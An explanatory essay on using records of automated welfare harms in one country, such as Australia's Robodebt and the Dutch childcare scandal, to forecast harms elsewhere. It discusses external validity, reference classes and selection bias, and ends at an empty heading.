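# Using AI harms seen in one jurisdiction to forecast harms in another

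## What such a forecast claims

One country may use an artificial intelligence (AI) or other automated decision system for years, and build up a record of court cases, audits and press investigations, before another country adopts anything similar. Legislators, officials and campaigners then use that record to predict what the later adopter will experience. Such predictions appear in debates on welfare, policing, lending and consumer chatbots, and they differ in how much they claim.

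Suppose a welfare agency is about to buy software that flags benefit claims as possibly fraudulent. Officials abroad who relied on similar software accused innocent people. The agency needs a forecast that gives it a quantity to plan around, which neither "it will happen here" nor "our courts and caseworkers are different" provides.

New Zealand's parliament had a similar argument on 29 May 2026, over a bill to let the Ministry of Social Development automate a much wider range of benefit decisions. Crimp reported in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that opposition members cited Robodebt, the automated scheme through which the Australian government wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients. An inquiry later found that Robodebt had caused suicides. The member who introduced the bill replied that the ministry would automate only simple, rules-based decisions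 and keep human judgement where it was needed.

In this example, Australia is the source jurisdiction, meaning the country, state or city that deployed a system first and where people observed its effects. New Zealand is the target jurisdiction, the place the forecast is about. Both jurisdictions can also be in the same country. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that looks for problems in food-stamp cases, and other American states will be able to treat them as sources.

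External validity is the extent to which a finding made in one setting holds in another. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, divide it into generalizability and transportability. Generalizability concerns inference from a sample to the population it came from, such as from a thousand Australian debt notices to all Australian debt notices. Transportability concerns inference to a population the sample did not come from. Statisticians also use the word for the formal conditions under which one can compute an effect for that other population. A forecast from one jurisdiction to another always involves the second kind of inference, which Findley and colleagues consider harder.

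They write the effect that a study measures as a sum:

measured effect = true effect in the population of interest + b<sub>S1</sub> + b<sub>S2</sub> + b<sub>P</sub> + b<sub>V</sub>

The b terms are biases. Two come from inside the study, because the people who received the treatment may have differed from the rest beforehand (b<sub>S1</sub>) or may have responded to it differently (b<sub>S2</sub>). The term b<sub>P</sub> arises when the people, places or period in the study differ from those the forecaster cares about, and b<sub>V</sub> arises when the treatment or the outcome differs. A flawless inquiry into an Australian scheme would bring b<sub>S1</sub> and b<sub>S2</sub> to zero but would not reduce b<sub>P</sub> and b<sub>V</sub>, because New Zealand would still have different claimants and different software. There is no routine for removing those two biases. EGAP's *10 Things You Need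 to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, stresses that extrapolation is not mechanical and needs a theory of which features of a place matter.

### Whether, how often and to whom

A forecast of harm may claim that the harm will occur in the target jurisdiction at all, that it will occur at a certain rate, or that it will affect certain people. People often don't distinguish these claims. For example, the Green Party's Menéndez March (2026) wrote in *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* that "We have seen where automating welfare decisions leads," citing Robodebt. Robodebt is strong evidence that such harm can happen. One documented case is enough to show that a wealthy democracy with independent courts can bill its own citizens for debts they do not owe, and anyone who thinks a similar neighbouring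 country is immune now has to explain why.

The example does not support any particular harm rate. A harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure, which is the number of people, decisions or uses in which the harm could occur. The harm here is mostly false accusation, which covers any case in which a system flags or penalises someone who did nothing wrong, from an unnecessary review to a debt notice.

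Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to pick out housing benefit claims for checking, and over three years more than 200,000 people wrongly faced investigation, according to a Guardian report preserved in the AI Incident Database. That count alone doesn't show how often the algorithm was wrong, because it could be a large or a tiny share of the claims flagged. According to the same report, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, so the department must have flagged roughly 300,000. Big Brother Watch, a privacy group that campaigns against such systems, obtained the data, but the figures are the department's own. Press reports and incident counts from abroad seldom include such a denominator, and they have other flaws as measures of rates.

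Who will bear the harm is a separate question, because it depends on who lives in the target jurisdiction and claims its benefits. In the Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system*, New Zealand officials wrote that Māori and Pacific peoples are over-represented among benefit recipients, so badly implemented automation may affect them more. They also conceded that it was difficult to predict how many clients in each group the changes would reach, and Australian figures could not have supplied those numbers.

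The harm need not take the same form, either. By August 2026 the New Zealand government had apologised to thousands of pensioners who had lost a winter heating payment, and *What's going on at the MSD?* (Oliver, 2026) reported a second error that had caused other people to miss benefit payments. These people missed money they were due, rather than being billed for false debts. Oliver ties the second error to a rushed change in the law, so the episode is poor evidence about automation in either direction. It does show a weakness in loosely worded forecasts. Menéndez March had warned of people being left without support they are legally entitled to, a warning broad enough to fit missed payments from any cause. Such a warning will often come true, but it gives an agency little to act on.

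### The chain from adoption to harm

To get from a foreign record to a number for the target jurisdiction, a forecaster needs three quantities:

expected harm = probability of adoption × exposure × harm rate

An outside observer might give the agency an even chance of buying the software. If the agency buys it, the observer expects it to review 1,000,000 claims in its first year, one per person, and to lead to a false accusation in 2% of them. The forecast is then 0.5 × 1,000,000 × 0.02 = 10,000 people wrongly accused. This is the average of 20,000 false accusations if the agency buys the software and none if it doesn't. An agency that has already signed the contract should set the probability of purchase to 1 and plan for 20,000.

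Since the terms multiply, an error in any of them changes the forecast by the same factor. The forecast of 10,000 falls to 2,000 if the true chance of adoption is 0.1, or to 500 if the agency runs the software on only 50,000 claims. It rises to 30,000 if the harm rate is 6%. Errors also compound. If all three estimates are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the forecast should have been 80,000 or 1,250.

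Adoption is the easiest term to forget, because the source jurisdiction has by definition adopted the system, but plans to adopt one elsewhere can fail. In 2024 the British government tried to make banks use algorithms to monitor customers' accounts for signs of benefit fraud, but the powers did not get through Parliament (Big Brother Watch, *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error*, 2024). A 2025 act then gave the authorities new powers to identify fraud, so a forecaster who had concluded that the whole project was over would have had to revise the forecast again.

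It can even be unclear whether adoption has happened. In October 2026 a minister told the Commons in a written answer, *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), that the DWP does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the department was testing a model that picks claims for review, with staff making every decision. The two statements are compatible, because a review is not a fraud investigation. A forecast that "Britain will adopt AI fraud detection" would be right or wrong depending on whether this test counts as adoption.

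Financial incentives can raise the probability. Under the 2025 American budget law, most states that make errors in at least 6% of food-stamp payments will eventually have to pay up to 15% of the cost of benefits. Blake gives the national error rate for fiscal 2025 as 10.62%. The prospect of paying gives a state a reason to buy error-catching software regardless of what happened elsewhere.

Forecasters misjudge exposure when they use the largest available number. About 36 million Americans receive food stamps, but the software in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia can reach only the people whose cases those states handle. Exposure also varies widely within a single agency. New Zealand's ministry pays the winter heating benefit automatically to over 900,000 people, while its automated treatment of child support affects an estimated 50,800 families a year. "New Zealand automates welfare decisions"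 describes both processes, though the first reaches roughly eighteen times as many recipients as the second.

The harm rate has to be in the same unit as the exposure, and misreading a foreign report on this point causes the largest errors. Suppose the software checks a million claims, flags 30,000, and is wrong about 20,000 of those. The harm rate is then 2% per claim checked and 67% per claim flagged, and both figures are correct. A forecaster who applies the 67% rate to a million claims checked will expect about 333,000 false accusations after allowing for adoption, when the correct figure is 10,000.

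The per-flag figure also depends on the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a given population or set of cases. If the software worked in a place with more faulty claims and correctly flagged 40,000 of them instead of 10,000, the same 20,000 mistakes would make up one flag in three instead of two in three, though honest claimants would fare no better or worse. Base rates from different countries are also hard to compare. The British minister put benefit fraud at 2.2%, whereas the American figure of 10.62% includes underpayments and consists largely of unintentional mistakes, so a forecaster who took it for a fraud rate would badly overestimate fraud.

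Harm rates can change even when the country, agency and benefit stay the same. When the DWP justified the national use of its housing benefit algorithm, it cited a pilot in which two thirds of the high-risk cases reviewed involved incorrect payments. After three years of ordinary use, the proportion was one third, according to Big Brother Watch. The share of reviews that fell on people with correct payments had doubled from one third to two thirds. At the pilot's rate, about 100,000 of some 300,000 flagged claims would have been reviewed needlessly, half the actual number. If a pilot was wrong by a factor of two about the same department's claimants, a forecast based on another country's record should allow for at least that much error.

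One possible cause is scale. A model that refers only its highest-scoring cases will tend to be right more often than the same model referring more cases from further down its list. The harm rate then depends on exposure, so a forecaster cannot combine the rate from a small deployment with the exposure from a large one. EGAP illustrates the general point with a job-training scheme. A small group of trainees may all find skilled work, but if everyone takes the course there may not be enough skilled jobs.

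The product also counts gross harm, without subtracting the false accusations that human caseworkers would make anyway. The agency may want to know how many the software would add. The New Zealand officials ran into this problem in their impact statement, where they found it hard to separate the effect of automation itself from the effect of the benefit rules it applies. A record from abroad cannot show how much harm the software added if it lacks a before-and-after comparison.

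### The reference class problem

An estimate of how likely harm is has to start from past cases. The cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to supply a starting estimate are called the reference class. Choosing it is a long-standing problem in the philosophy of probability. As Hájek (2007) describes it in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, one can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification.

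The agency's purchase belongs to the classes of automated benefit systems, systems by this vendor, and systems in countries with strong courts. Suppose large-scale false accusation followed in 12 of 30 automated benefit systems, 1 of the vendor's 5 systems, and 2 of 20 systems of all kinds in countries with strong courts. The forecaster could then start from 40%, 20% or 10%, and each rate would be accurate for its class. Combining the descriptions would give a class that more closely resembles the agency's case, but this vendor may have only one benefit system in countries with strong courts, or none, which is too little data to estimate a rate. Broader classes have enough data but resemble the case less.

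Hájek argues that this is a difficulty not only for frequentists, who define probability as a proportion within a class, as philosophers had often assumed, but also for the other accounts of probability, at least in any version informative enough to guide action. In his view, part of the difficulty disappears once one accepts that every probability is conditional. Any probability that the agency will wrongly accuse people on a large scale is then a probability given some condition, such as that it runs an automated benefit system or that the courts are strong. Hájek concedes that this still leaves the practical question of which conditional probability to act on.

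Much of the New Zealand debate was in effect a dispute over which class of cases the bill belonged to. The Greens placed it among automated welfare decisions, of which Australia's Robodebt is the prominent example. The government placed it among simple, rules-based processes, and the ministry's public Work and Income page, *Modernising our processes*, makes the same distinction, citing clear criteria, no discretion and no generative AI. Te Pāti Māori's Oriini Kaipara compared it with the ministry's own past conduct, including what Kaipara called its unlawful pursuit of beneficiaries for debt. The government's choice is the weakest of these as a reason to set Australia aside, because it does not exclude Robodebt, which was itself a rules-based calculation. Robodebt averaged a person's annual income across the year and treated the result as fortnightly earnings.

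No formula can determine the right reference class. A forecaster can name the class before looking up its base rate, which makes it harder to choose one that gives a convenient answer. The forecaster can also report the estimate under several classes. If the estimates range from 10% to 40%, the agency can see that past cases leave the forecast very uncertain.

How far to trust the source jurisdiction's record depends on what one thinks produces the harm. Some think early harms are warnings for everyone, because the same technology used by agencies with the same incentives will do the same damage. Others think harm depends on local context, so the target jurisdiction's own laws, data and staff are better evidence than anything that happened abroad. A middle view is that the mechanism of a harm carries over but its frequency does not. On this view, a forecaster can use the foreign explanation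 of a harm but needs local data to estimate how often it will occur. The forecaster can use that data in a transport formula, which re-weights the foreign result to fit the local population, or to check calibration, meaning whether predicted probabilities match what happens.

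## The view that early harms are warnings for everyone

People who treat early harms as warnings for everyone expect a system that harmed people in one country to harm people in the next country that adopts it, unless that government does something differently. Human rights bodies, campaigners and legal scholars have applied this view mainly to welfare, and one of its broadest statements came from the United Nations.

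### Alston's forecast

In October 2019 Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, warned the General Assembly in a report on the digital welfare state, *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019), that humankind was at risk of "stumbling, zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia" unless it changed course quickly. In that future, governments would match data without restriction and punish the slightest irregularity in a claimant's record, while sparing the well-off. They would monitor claimants around the clock, set conditions on their food, drink and reproductive choices, and harshly punish anyone who stepped out of line. Alston also thought it highly likely that predictive systems would reproduce and worsen the biases in existing data and policies.

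Alston had made official visits to the United States and the United Kingdom, met specialists in Berlin and Princeton, and received some 60 submissions from 22 governments and from organisations and individuals in 34 countries, including India, Nigeria, Australia and El Salvador. Similar complaints came from very different places. Welfare payment cards caused much the same problems in Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, where people struggled to use their benefits, felt ashamed of the cards and had their spending monitored. Alston also listed systems whose legal basis was missing or contested in Australia, Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands and India.

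Alston based the forecast on the weak position of claimants and the motives of governments, which found the promise of savings and less fraud "irresistible". Alston did not extrapolate from a measured trend. The forecast was also conditional, because Alston insisted that these systems reflect political choices and are not the inevitable result of scientific progress.

Alston gave no date, rate or list of countries, so it is hard to say what would have proved the forecast wrong. Gilman (2026) declares in the law review article *Code and Consequences* that "the dystopia is here". The article examines three systems in detail, namely the Dutch childcare benefit system, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, which accused unemployed people of fraud. These systems support Alston's description of a pattern, but they cannot confirm the forecast because all three were running before Alston made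 it.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) allows a slightly better test. It lists nine countries under the heading "a decade of harmful state practices". Five of them (Colombia, Denmark, France, Spain and Sweden) were not among the 34 countries in Alston's consultation, so people have since reported harm in countries it did not cover. The test is still weak, because some of that decade came before 2019 and Amnesty was looking for countries where harm had occurred.

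### The same faults on three continents

Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, argues that the failures of the American, Dutch and Australian systems had "striking similarities". The agencies relied on inaccurate data and faulty code. They did not explain their accusations and gave people no meaningful chance to contest them. Claimants had to prove their innocence, and officials obscured the problems once they became systemic. Some systems also discriminated by race, gender or national origin.

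Gilman describes the Michigan system as apparently a rudimentary set of rules that searched for discrepancies, whereas the Dutch one had machine-learning elements that were meant to predict who was likely to commit fraud. If such different programs led to similar harm, the harm more likely came from how agencies used them than from the software. In that case, an agency cannot dismiss the foreign cases by pointing out that its own software is simpler or more advanced.

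Gilman adds two reasons to expect trouble elsewhere. A faulty algorithm repeats its error across the whole caseload, while a biased caseworker can wrong only the people whose cases they handle. Fraud is also rare, so a machine-learning system has few examples to learn from and false accusations are hard to avoid. Suppose 2% of a million claims are fraudulent, and a system catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. It flags 18,000 fraudulent claims and 49,000 honest ones, so 73% of its flags are wrong. The same calculation applies in any country where fraud is rare, although the 90% and the 5% will vary.

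Amnesty International drew a general lesson from the Dutch case in 2021. Its *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) addresses nine recommendations "to all states, including the Netherlands" and only two to the Dutch government alone. The accompanying press release is titled *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Amnesty International (2025) made a broader claim when it launched a toolkit for investigating public-sector algorithms, writing of a common outcome "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which governments deploy them.

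Others also treated the Dutch case as a warning. The Berkman Klein Center's *Automated racism* (2021) quotes Nani Jansen Reventlow, who wrote that the EU "can't afford to ignore what is happening in the Netherlands". Heikkilä's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's top digital official, called the scandal exactly what every government should be scared of.

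Amnesty International wants every government to stop using nationality and ethnicity to score people for suspected fraud or crime, on the ground that this is racial profiling and violates human rights. This argument does not depend on a forecast. If it is right, a government should stop even if it expects few false accusations. The prediction that other countries will see a scandal on the Dutch scale needs more support, because the algorithm was only one of the causes. Amnesty calls it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. Harsh rules, ruthless debt recovery and officials' failure to act on warnings also contributed. Another country might therefore copy the algorithm and do less damage, or do great damage with harsh rules and no algorithm.

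### From similar pressures to similar harm

None of these writers sets out the whole argument as a chain, but together they supply one:

1. Governments in different countries face similar pressure to cut welfare spending and to be seen fighting fraud.
2. They respond by buying similar systems, often from the same companies.
3. The people whom these systems wrongly accuse have few practical ways to appeal, so errors persist.
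4. Similar systems, adopted for similar reasons and corrected equally badly, will therefore do similar harm.

The claim about pressure has good support. In *Replicating the digital welfare state*, a blog post on how policies move between countries, Dent identifies the shared priorities as lower spending, greater efficiency, less fraud and smoother service. Dent adds that politicians scrutinize new technology less because they fear looking behind the times. Alston also mentions the prestige of being at the cutting edge, and found that governments often decided to go digital without a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis.

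The evidence on vendors is more mixed. Ontario built its welfare system on Cúram, an IBM package that agencies in Australia, Germany, New Zealand and the United States also used. The province's auditor found errors in eligibility and payments involving about 140 million Canadian dollars. But agencies can customise Cúram, and Alston describes no comparable audit in the other four countries. Governments also copy one another's designs. Over 20 countries reportedly showed interest in imitating Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, but they may not have adopted it.

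Vendors can keep winning contracts after a project fails. Texas cancelled an $899 million contract with the consulting firm Accenture in 2007, after benefit applications piled up and eligible people were turned away. Gilman reports that Accenture still sold its services in other states and won new contracts in Texas. Most of Gilman's examples of repeat business are American, so the argument from shared vendors is stronger between American states than between continents.

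Alston describes claimants in several countries who could not understand a decision well enough to challenge it, and systems that left no room for questions or extenuating circumstances. Gilman argues that even a fair hearing corrects only one accusation and leaves the faulty program running. Courts can stop a whole scheme, however, and Alston notes that a Polish one that sorted unemployed people for assistance was held unconstitutional. How often courts do this varies by country, which weakens the inference that similar harm will occur elsewhere.

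Even if every premise holds, the conclusion covers only the kind of harm and leaves the harm rate and the exposure open.

### Acting on a weak analogy

Holders of this view can concede all of that and still argue that governments should act, because wrongly ignoring a warning may cost far more than wrongly heeding it. Let *p* be the probability of large-scale harm if the agency does nothing, *L* the loss if the harm occurs and *C* the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. The precaution pays when

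*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose an independent audit costs 2 million and a scandal would cost 200 million. The audit pays if the probability of a scandal exceeds 2/200, or 1%. At a probability of 5%, the expected loss is 10 million, five times the price of the audit, so an agency could consistently order the audit while thinking a scandal unlikely.

A weak analogy can therefore justify acting even if it doesn't support a confident forecast. If the agency's reference classes put the risk at 10%, 20% or 40%, it can order the audit without settling which is right, because all three exceed the 1% threshold. This assumes that the audit would prevent the whole loss. If it has only a 50% chance of doing so, the threshold doubles to 2%.

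More expensive precautions need better evidence. Cancelling software that would save 30 million is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 15%, so it matters whether that probability is 10% or 20%. Gilman's proposal to legally require testing before deployment is among the cheaper precautions, as is Amnesty's mandatory human rights impact assessment. Banning whole types of system costs more wherever those systems would have worked.

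The value placed on the loss matters as much as the probability. Alston complained that official cost-benefit analyses are financial balance sheets that leave out dignity, autonomy and privacy. If counting them raised the loss from 200 million to 500 million, the threshold for cancelling would fall from 15% to 6%. Two officials who both forecast a 10% risk could therefore disagree about whether to cancel the software.

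A warning is not always worth acting on, even when the harm would cost far more than the precaution. An agency that ordered a 2 million audit for each of 40 separate dangers, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a 200 million loss, would spend 80 million to avoid an expected loss of 8 million. At these costs, an audit is worthwhile only if the chance of the loss is above 1%. A well-documented case abroad is useful because it shows that a danger is more than speculation.

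### Scandals without a denominator

The main objection is that people learn about these systems because they went wrong. Gilman chose three cases that were "well-documented", and Amnesty lists its nine countries under a heading about harm. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, told Heikkilä that fraud prediction based on profiling should be banned because "we have seen only very bad outcomes". A politician would seldom have heard about a system that worked without problems.

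Looking only at systems that caused scandals, which social scientists call selecting on the outcome, leaves a forecaster with no base rate. The same three scandals would mean a rate of 50% among 6 comparable systems but 1% among 300.

Studying only scandals also makes it harder to infer causes from the faults they share. Suppose 10 of 100 systems caused scandals, and none of those 10 gave claimants an explanation. If 45 of the other 90 also gave none, then 10 of the 55 systems without explanations (18%) caused scandals, compared with none of the 45 that gave them, so the missing explanations look important. If none of the other 90 gave explanations either, the missing explanations cannot account for why only 10 systems caused scandals. Someone who studied only the 10 scandals could not tell these two situations apart. Gilman's list of common deficiencies has this limitation, even if it describes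 each case accurately.

Alston anticipated being called one-sided and replied that digital welfare already had a great many cheerleaders and too few people "counselling sober reflection on the downsides". That is a fair defence of a report meant to correct a debate. Vendors also choose their examples selectively, and Dent notes that they use case studies of early adopters to win over governments that lag behind. But combining the vendors' success stories with the failures campaigners cite does not produce a representative sample.

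A better reply is that some systems without a scandal have caused harm that nobody has found yet. The Dutch tax authorities introduced their algorithm in 2013, and the scandal became public in 2018, so a researcher counting scandals in 2017 would have recorded none in the Netherlands. Amnesty International says the affected parents did not know the authorities were racially profiling them. Counts of known scandals are therefore likely to be too low, though nobody can say by how much. But a forecaster who assumed that every system without a known scandal had caused undiscovered harm would make the view impossible to refute.

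People who hold this view could also point to investigations outside the Netherlands. The European AI & Society Fund's *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe* reports similar problems in Denmark, Sweden and France, and Amnesty spent more than two years investigating the Danish system. These findings show that the Netherlands was not unique, but they can't be used to estimate how common such problems are, because investigations that find nothing are less likely to be published. Some findings are also contested. The Danish authorities pushed back, according to an editor's note in GIJN's *How We Did It*, an account of the Danish investigation.

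The unequal-costs argument offers a reply that doesn't require an exact rate. The risk would fall to the audit's 1% threshold if Gilman's three scandals were the only ones among 300 comparable systems, or if Amnesty's nine countries, counted as one scandal each, were the only ones among 900. Whether that many systems exist depends on whether one counts agencies or models. Few countries have more than a handful of large benefit agencies, but Gilman cites a report that Denmark's benefits agency alone was using about 60 AI and machine-learning models in 2019. Five such agencies would have 300 models, although a fault in one of 60 models may not cause a loss of 200 million.

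A proper count would need a list of systems drawn up before anyone knew which would fail. Amnesty recommends that every government publish a register of the algorithmic systems its public sector uses. The recommendation is meant to provide transparency, but the registers would also give forecasters a total to compare the number of failures against.

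## The view that each country's context decides the outcome

Someone who thinks an AI system's effects depend mainly on where it runs would rather forecast from imperfect local evidence than from excellent foreign evidence. Even a complete register of foreign systems would not satisfy them. Most of the support for this view comes from development economics, where researchers have measured the same policy in many countries and can check how well one country's result predicts another's.

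In the 1990s the World Bank funded a nutrition programme in Bangladesh that copied the design of a successful one in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Both gave mothers extra food and advice, but the Bangladeshi programme achieved little. Williams (2019) explains that mothers in rural Tamil Nadu usually shopped and decided who ate what, whereas in rural Bangladesh men shopped and mothers-in-law decided. The Bangladeshi mothers learned what the programme taught, but most of the food went to other members of the family.

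The context that matters can be smaller than a country. Pritchett (2021), in *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, cites a Kenyan education programme that worked when a non-governmental organisation ran it and had no effect when the government did. By the same reasoning, one agency's experience with software may be a poor guide for another agency in the same country.

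### Weak local evidence against strong foreign evidence

*Context Matters for Size* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2013) compares two ways of predicting what a policy will do in a country. One uses ordinary local data, comparing people who received the policy with people who did not and adjusting for recorded differences such as income. These estimates are biased because people choose whether to take part. For example, parents who pay for a private school may also help more with homework, and the estimate wrongly counts the effect of that help as an effect of the school. The other uses the result of a randomised experiment from elsewhere, which removes this bias but only for the place where researchers ran it.

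One of their examples is class size. An experiment in Tennessee implied that ten more pupils in a class lowered test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, a large effect since a year of schooling is often estimated to raise scores by 0.3 to 0.4. An Indian experiment implied that ten more pupils raised scores by 0.064, though the researchers could not distinguish that from zero. The biased Indian comparison gave 0.027. A prediction of the Indian experiment's result would therefore have been off by 0.037 using the biased Indian comparison and by 0.334 using the Tennessee experiment, an error nine times as large.

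Local data also performed better in the other four bodies of research they examined. For private schooling, one of the four, estimates of the effect ranged from slightly negative in Chile to 0.98 standard deviations in Kenya. But they called the exercise "illustrative more than definitive", and few studies had measured both the biased and the unbiased figure in the same place.

Pritchett's 2021 paper used more countries. It compared ways of predicting how much private schools raise test scores in each of 32 countries, using root mean square error, a measure of the typical miss that gives large misses more weight. Predicting each country's effect from the average across all the countries gave about three times the error of using that country's own biased estimate. Pritchett compares this to guessing men's heights. If men's heights have a standard deviation of three inches and every man overstates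 his by one inch, believing them gives an error of one inch, while assuming every man is of average height gives an error of three.

The factor of three depends on an assumption. Nobody has run an experiment in all 32 countries, so Pritchett took the true effect to be halfway between each country's local estimate and a lower bound that allows for unrecorded differences between families. If the lower bound is the true effect, the errors are 0.234 for the international average and 0.171 for the local estimates, a ratio of about 1.4. Both versions also favour local data to some extent, because Pritchett calculates the "true" effect from the same national data as the estimate being tested. *"Rely (only) on the Rigorous Evidence" is Bad Advice* (Pritchett, 2023) reports that, in a later analysis of 29 countries, leaving out Morocco was enough to make the international average slightly better than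 the local estimates. The schooling evidence therefore favours local data less than the factor of three suggests.

Forecasts based on a single country can be especially inaccurate. In Pritchett's 2021 paper, using Morocco's private-school effect to predict the effect in other countries gave five times the error of the local estimates, because private pupils in Morocco were unusually far ahead. Australia and the Netherlands are well known for automated welfare because their systems went badly wrong, so they may be outliers too. Even so, the paper's best forecast gave the international average some weight, up to nearly 40% on the assumption least favourable to local data.

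The results for microcredit (small loans to poor households) are mixed. Pritchett and Sandefur (2015), in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, found that the advantage of local evidence shrank as researchers ran more experiments abroad, though it might never reverse. Across six countries, local data always predicted business profits better, but the average of all the experiments predicted household consumption slightly better.

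Some of the apparent variation between countries is also chance. Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, analysed seven microcredit experiments together and found that the true differences between them were moderate. About 60% of the observed variation came from chance differences in who was sampled, and VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* notes that this makes the real variation smaller than Pritchett and Sandefur had thought. Chance can mislead readers of AI audits in the same way. If a system wrongly accuses 20% of the people it flags in both of two countries, audits of 100 flags in each country could easily report 16% in one and 24% in the other, and a reader might look for a cultural explanation when the true rates are the same.

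### Borrowing the correction instead of the effect

Pritchett and Sandefur also make a logical argument against assuming that an effect is the same everywhere. Leaving aside sampling error,

local estimate = true effect + bias

If local estimates differ between countries, then the true effects differ, the biases differ, or both do. Pritchett illustrates this with wages. In the ordinary comparison of migrants with people who stayed home, workers with little schooling earn 7.86 times as much in the United States as in India, and 2.08 times as much as in the Dominican Republic. If the true figure for both were 4.87, the average across 42 countries, the bias would have to be +2.99 for India and −2.79 for the Dominican Republic. That would mean Indian migrants were much more capable earners than the people they left behind and Dominican migrants were much less capable, but other evidence suggests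 that Dominican migrants are slightly more capable.

The claim that harm rates are universal has the same difficulty. If software falsely accused 1% of claimants according to one country's records and 6% according to another's, anyone who believes the true rates are equal has to explain how differences in record-keeping alone produced the gap.

An experiment can measure both a policy's effect and the bias in non-experimental estimates of that effect, and a forecaster can apply either result to another country. New Zealand once allocated some work visas to Tongans by lottery. The lottery showed that migrating multiplied wages by 3.63, while the non-experimental estimate was 4.83, which was too high by 1.2. For Guatemalans moving to the United States, the non-experimental estimate is 3.2. A forecaster who applies the Tongan effect would replace that estimate with 3.63, while one who applies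 the Tongan bias would subtract 1.2 and get 2.0.

Pritchett tested both methods against uncorrected local data, with these root mean square errors:

| Policy | Average effect of all countries | Country's own estimate | Own estimate minus average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage multiple from moving to the US (42 countries) | 3.26 | 1.70 | 1.48 |
| Test-score gain from private school, in standard deviations (29 countries) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

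Correcting the local figure worked best in both cases. The bias varied less than the effects did, though Pritchett found that it tends to be larger for migrants from more distant countries.

A welfare agency could use foreign audits to estimate how many false accusations its own software had produced. If auditors abroad found that complaints had revealed only a quarter of the false accusations there, an agency that had upheld 500 complaints could estimate its own total at about 2,000, without assuming that it matched the foreign total.

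Relying on local evidence requires the agency to have a record of its own. Brien (2026) reviews this debate in *What to Do When the Evidence Wasn't Made for Your Country* and urges ministers to start from corrected local data, but concedes that the international average is the right starting point for a new kind of programme with no local history. An agency buying its first fraud-detection software is in that position. It could run a pilot, but in the British housing benefit pilot the share of needless reviews was only half that in ordinary use. Pritchett's local estimates come from policies already running at full scale, not from pilots.

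### Predicting where a foreign result will mislead

A forecaster would like to know in advance when foreign results will predict well and when they will predict badly. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2015), in *From Local to Global*, studied this using a natural experiment that they could repeat in many places. Parents whose first two children are both boys or both girls are more likely to have a third. Because a child's sex is close to random in most countries, comparing these parents with those who have a boy and a girl works much like an experiment. Census records from 1960 onward let them make this comparison 166 times across 61 countries.

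On average, having two children of the same sex raised the chance of a third by about four percentage points. According to a summary published by the IGC, a research centre on economic growth, the effects ranged from slightly negative to a 15% increase.

To measure prediction error, the team used other censuses to predict the effect in a target census, then compared the prediction with the effect found in the target's own data. They did this for roughly 28,000 pairs of censuses, and also predicted each census's effect from all the others pooled.

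Prediction error was close to zero when the two places were alike and grew with the differences between them. A typical gap (one standard deviation) in a characteristic such as mothers' education or national income raised the error by 0.05 to 0.1, more than the average effect. Physical distance made no clear difference below about 10,000 kilometres. If the same is true of welfare software, New Zealand's closeness to Australia matters less than whether the two countries have similar benefit rules and appeal rights.

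The team then asked whether it helped more to adjust for differences between individuals or between countries. Adjusting for mothers' age and education and their husbands' education reduced the error somewhat when predicting third children, but did little when predicting whether the mothers worked. Adjusting for country-level features, including income per head, women's employment and the origin of the legal system, removed almost all the error for third children and much of it for work. Dehejia and colleagues point out that even the influence of individual characteristics depends on the setting, since a 35-year-old woman in a poor country may respond differently from one the same age in a rich country.

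A common way to adapt foreign figures is to re-weight them, for example by adjusting Dutch results to match the ages and incomes of claimants elsewhere. This is valid under certain formal conditions. But if Dutch claimants had no practical way to appeal and claimants elsewhere do, matching ages and incomes will not correct for the main difference between them.

More evidence helped, but choosing the best-matched foreign census gave fairly reliable predictions only from about 1985, when 54 samples were available. After that, the average error stayed between −0.03 and 0.02, which can still be three quarters of the average effect. In an earlier version of the study, Dehejia and colleagues reported that simply pooling all the available evidence did not bring the error steadily towards zero. People forecasting AI harms do not have 54 comparable welfare fraud systems with known harm rates.

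The study also gives some reason to doubt old local evidence. In the early years, a country's own previous census, usually at least ten years old, was a worse guide than a census from the nearest other country. Similarly, if an agency's last audit predates its current software, that audit may be no better a guide than a recent one from abroad.

Extrapolation is harder when the policies are not identical. The economist Eva Vivalt compared evaluations of many kinds of development programme and found that the effects of supposedly the same programme varied widely, both between studies and within them. Government-run programmes tended to do worse than those run by non-governmental organisations. Dehejia and colleagues note that knowing a programme's type, region, operator and target outcome helped only modestly to predict its effect. Their own natural experiment was the same everywhere, whereas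 "AI fraud detection" covers both simple rules and machine learning, so Vivalt's results are probably the closer parallel for forecasting AI harms.

### Why the first adopters may be unusual

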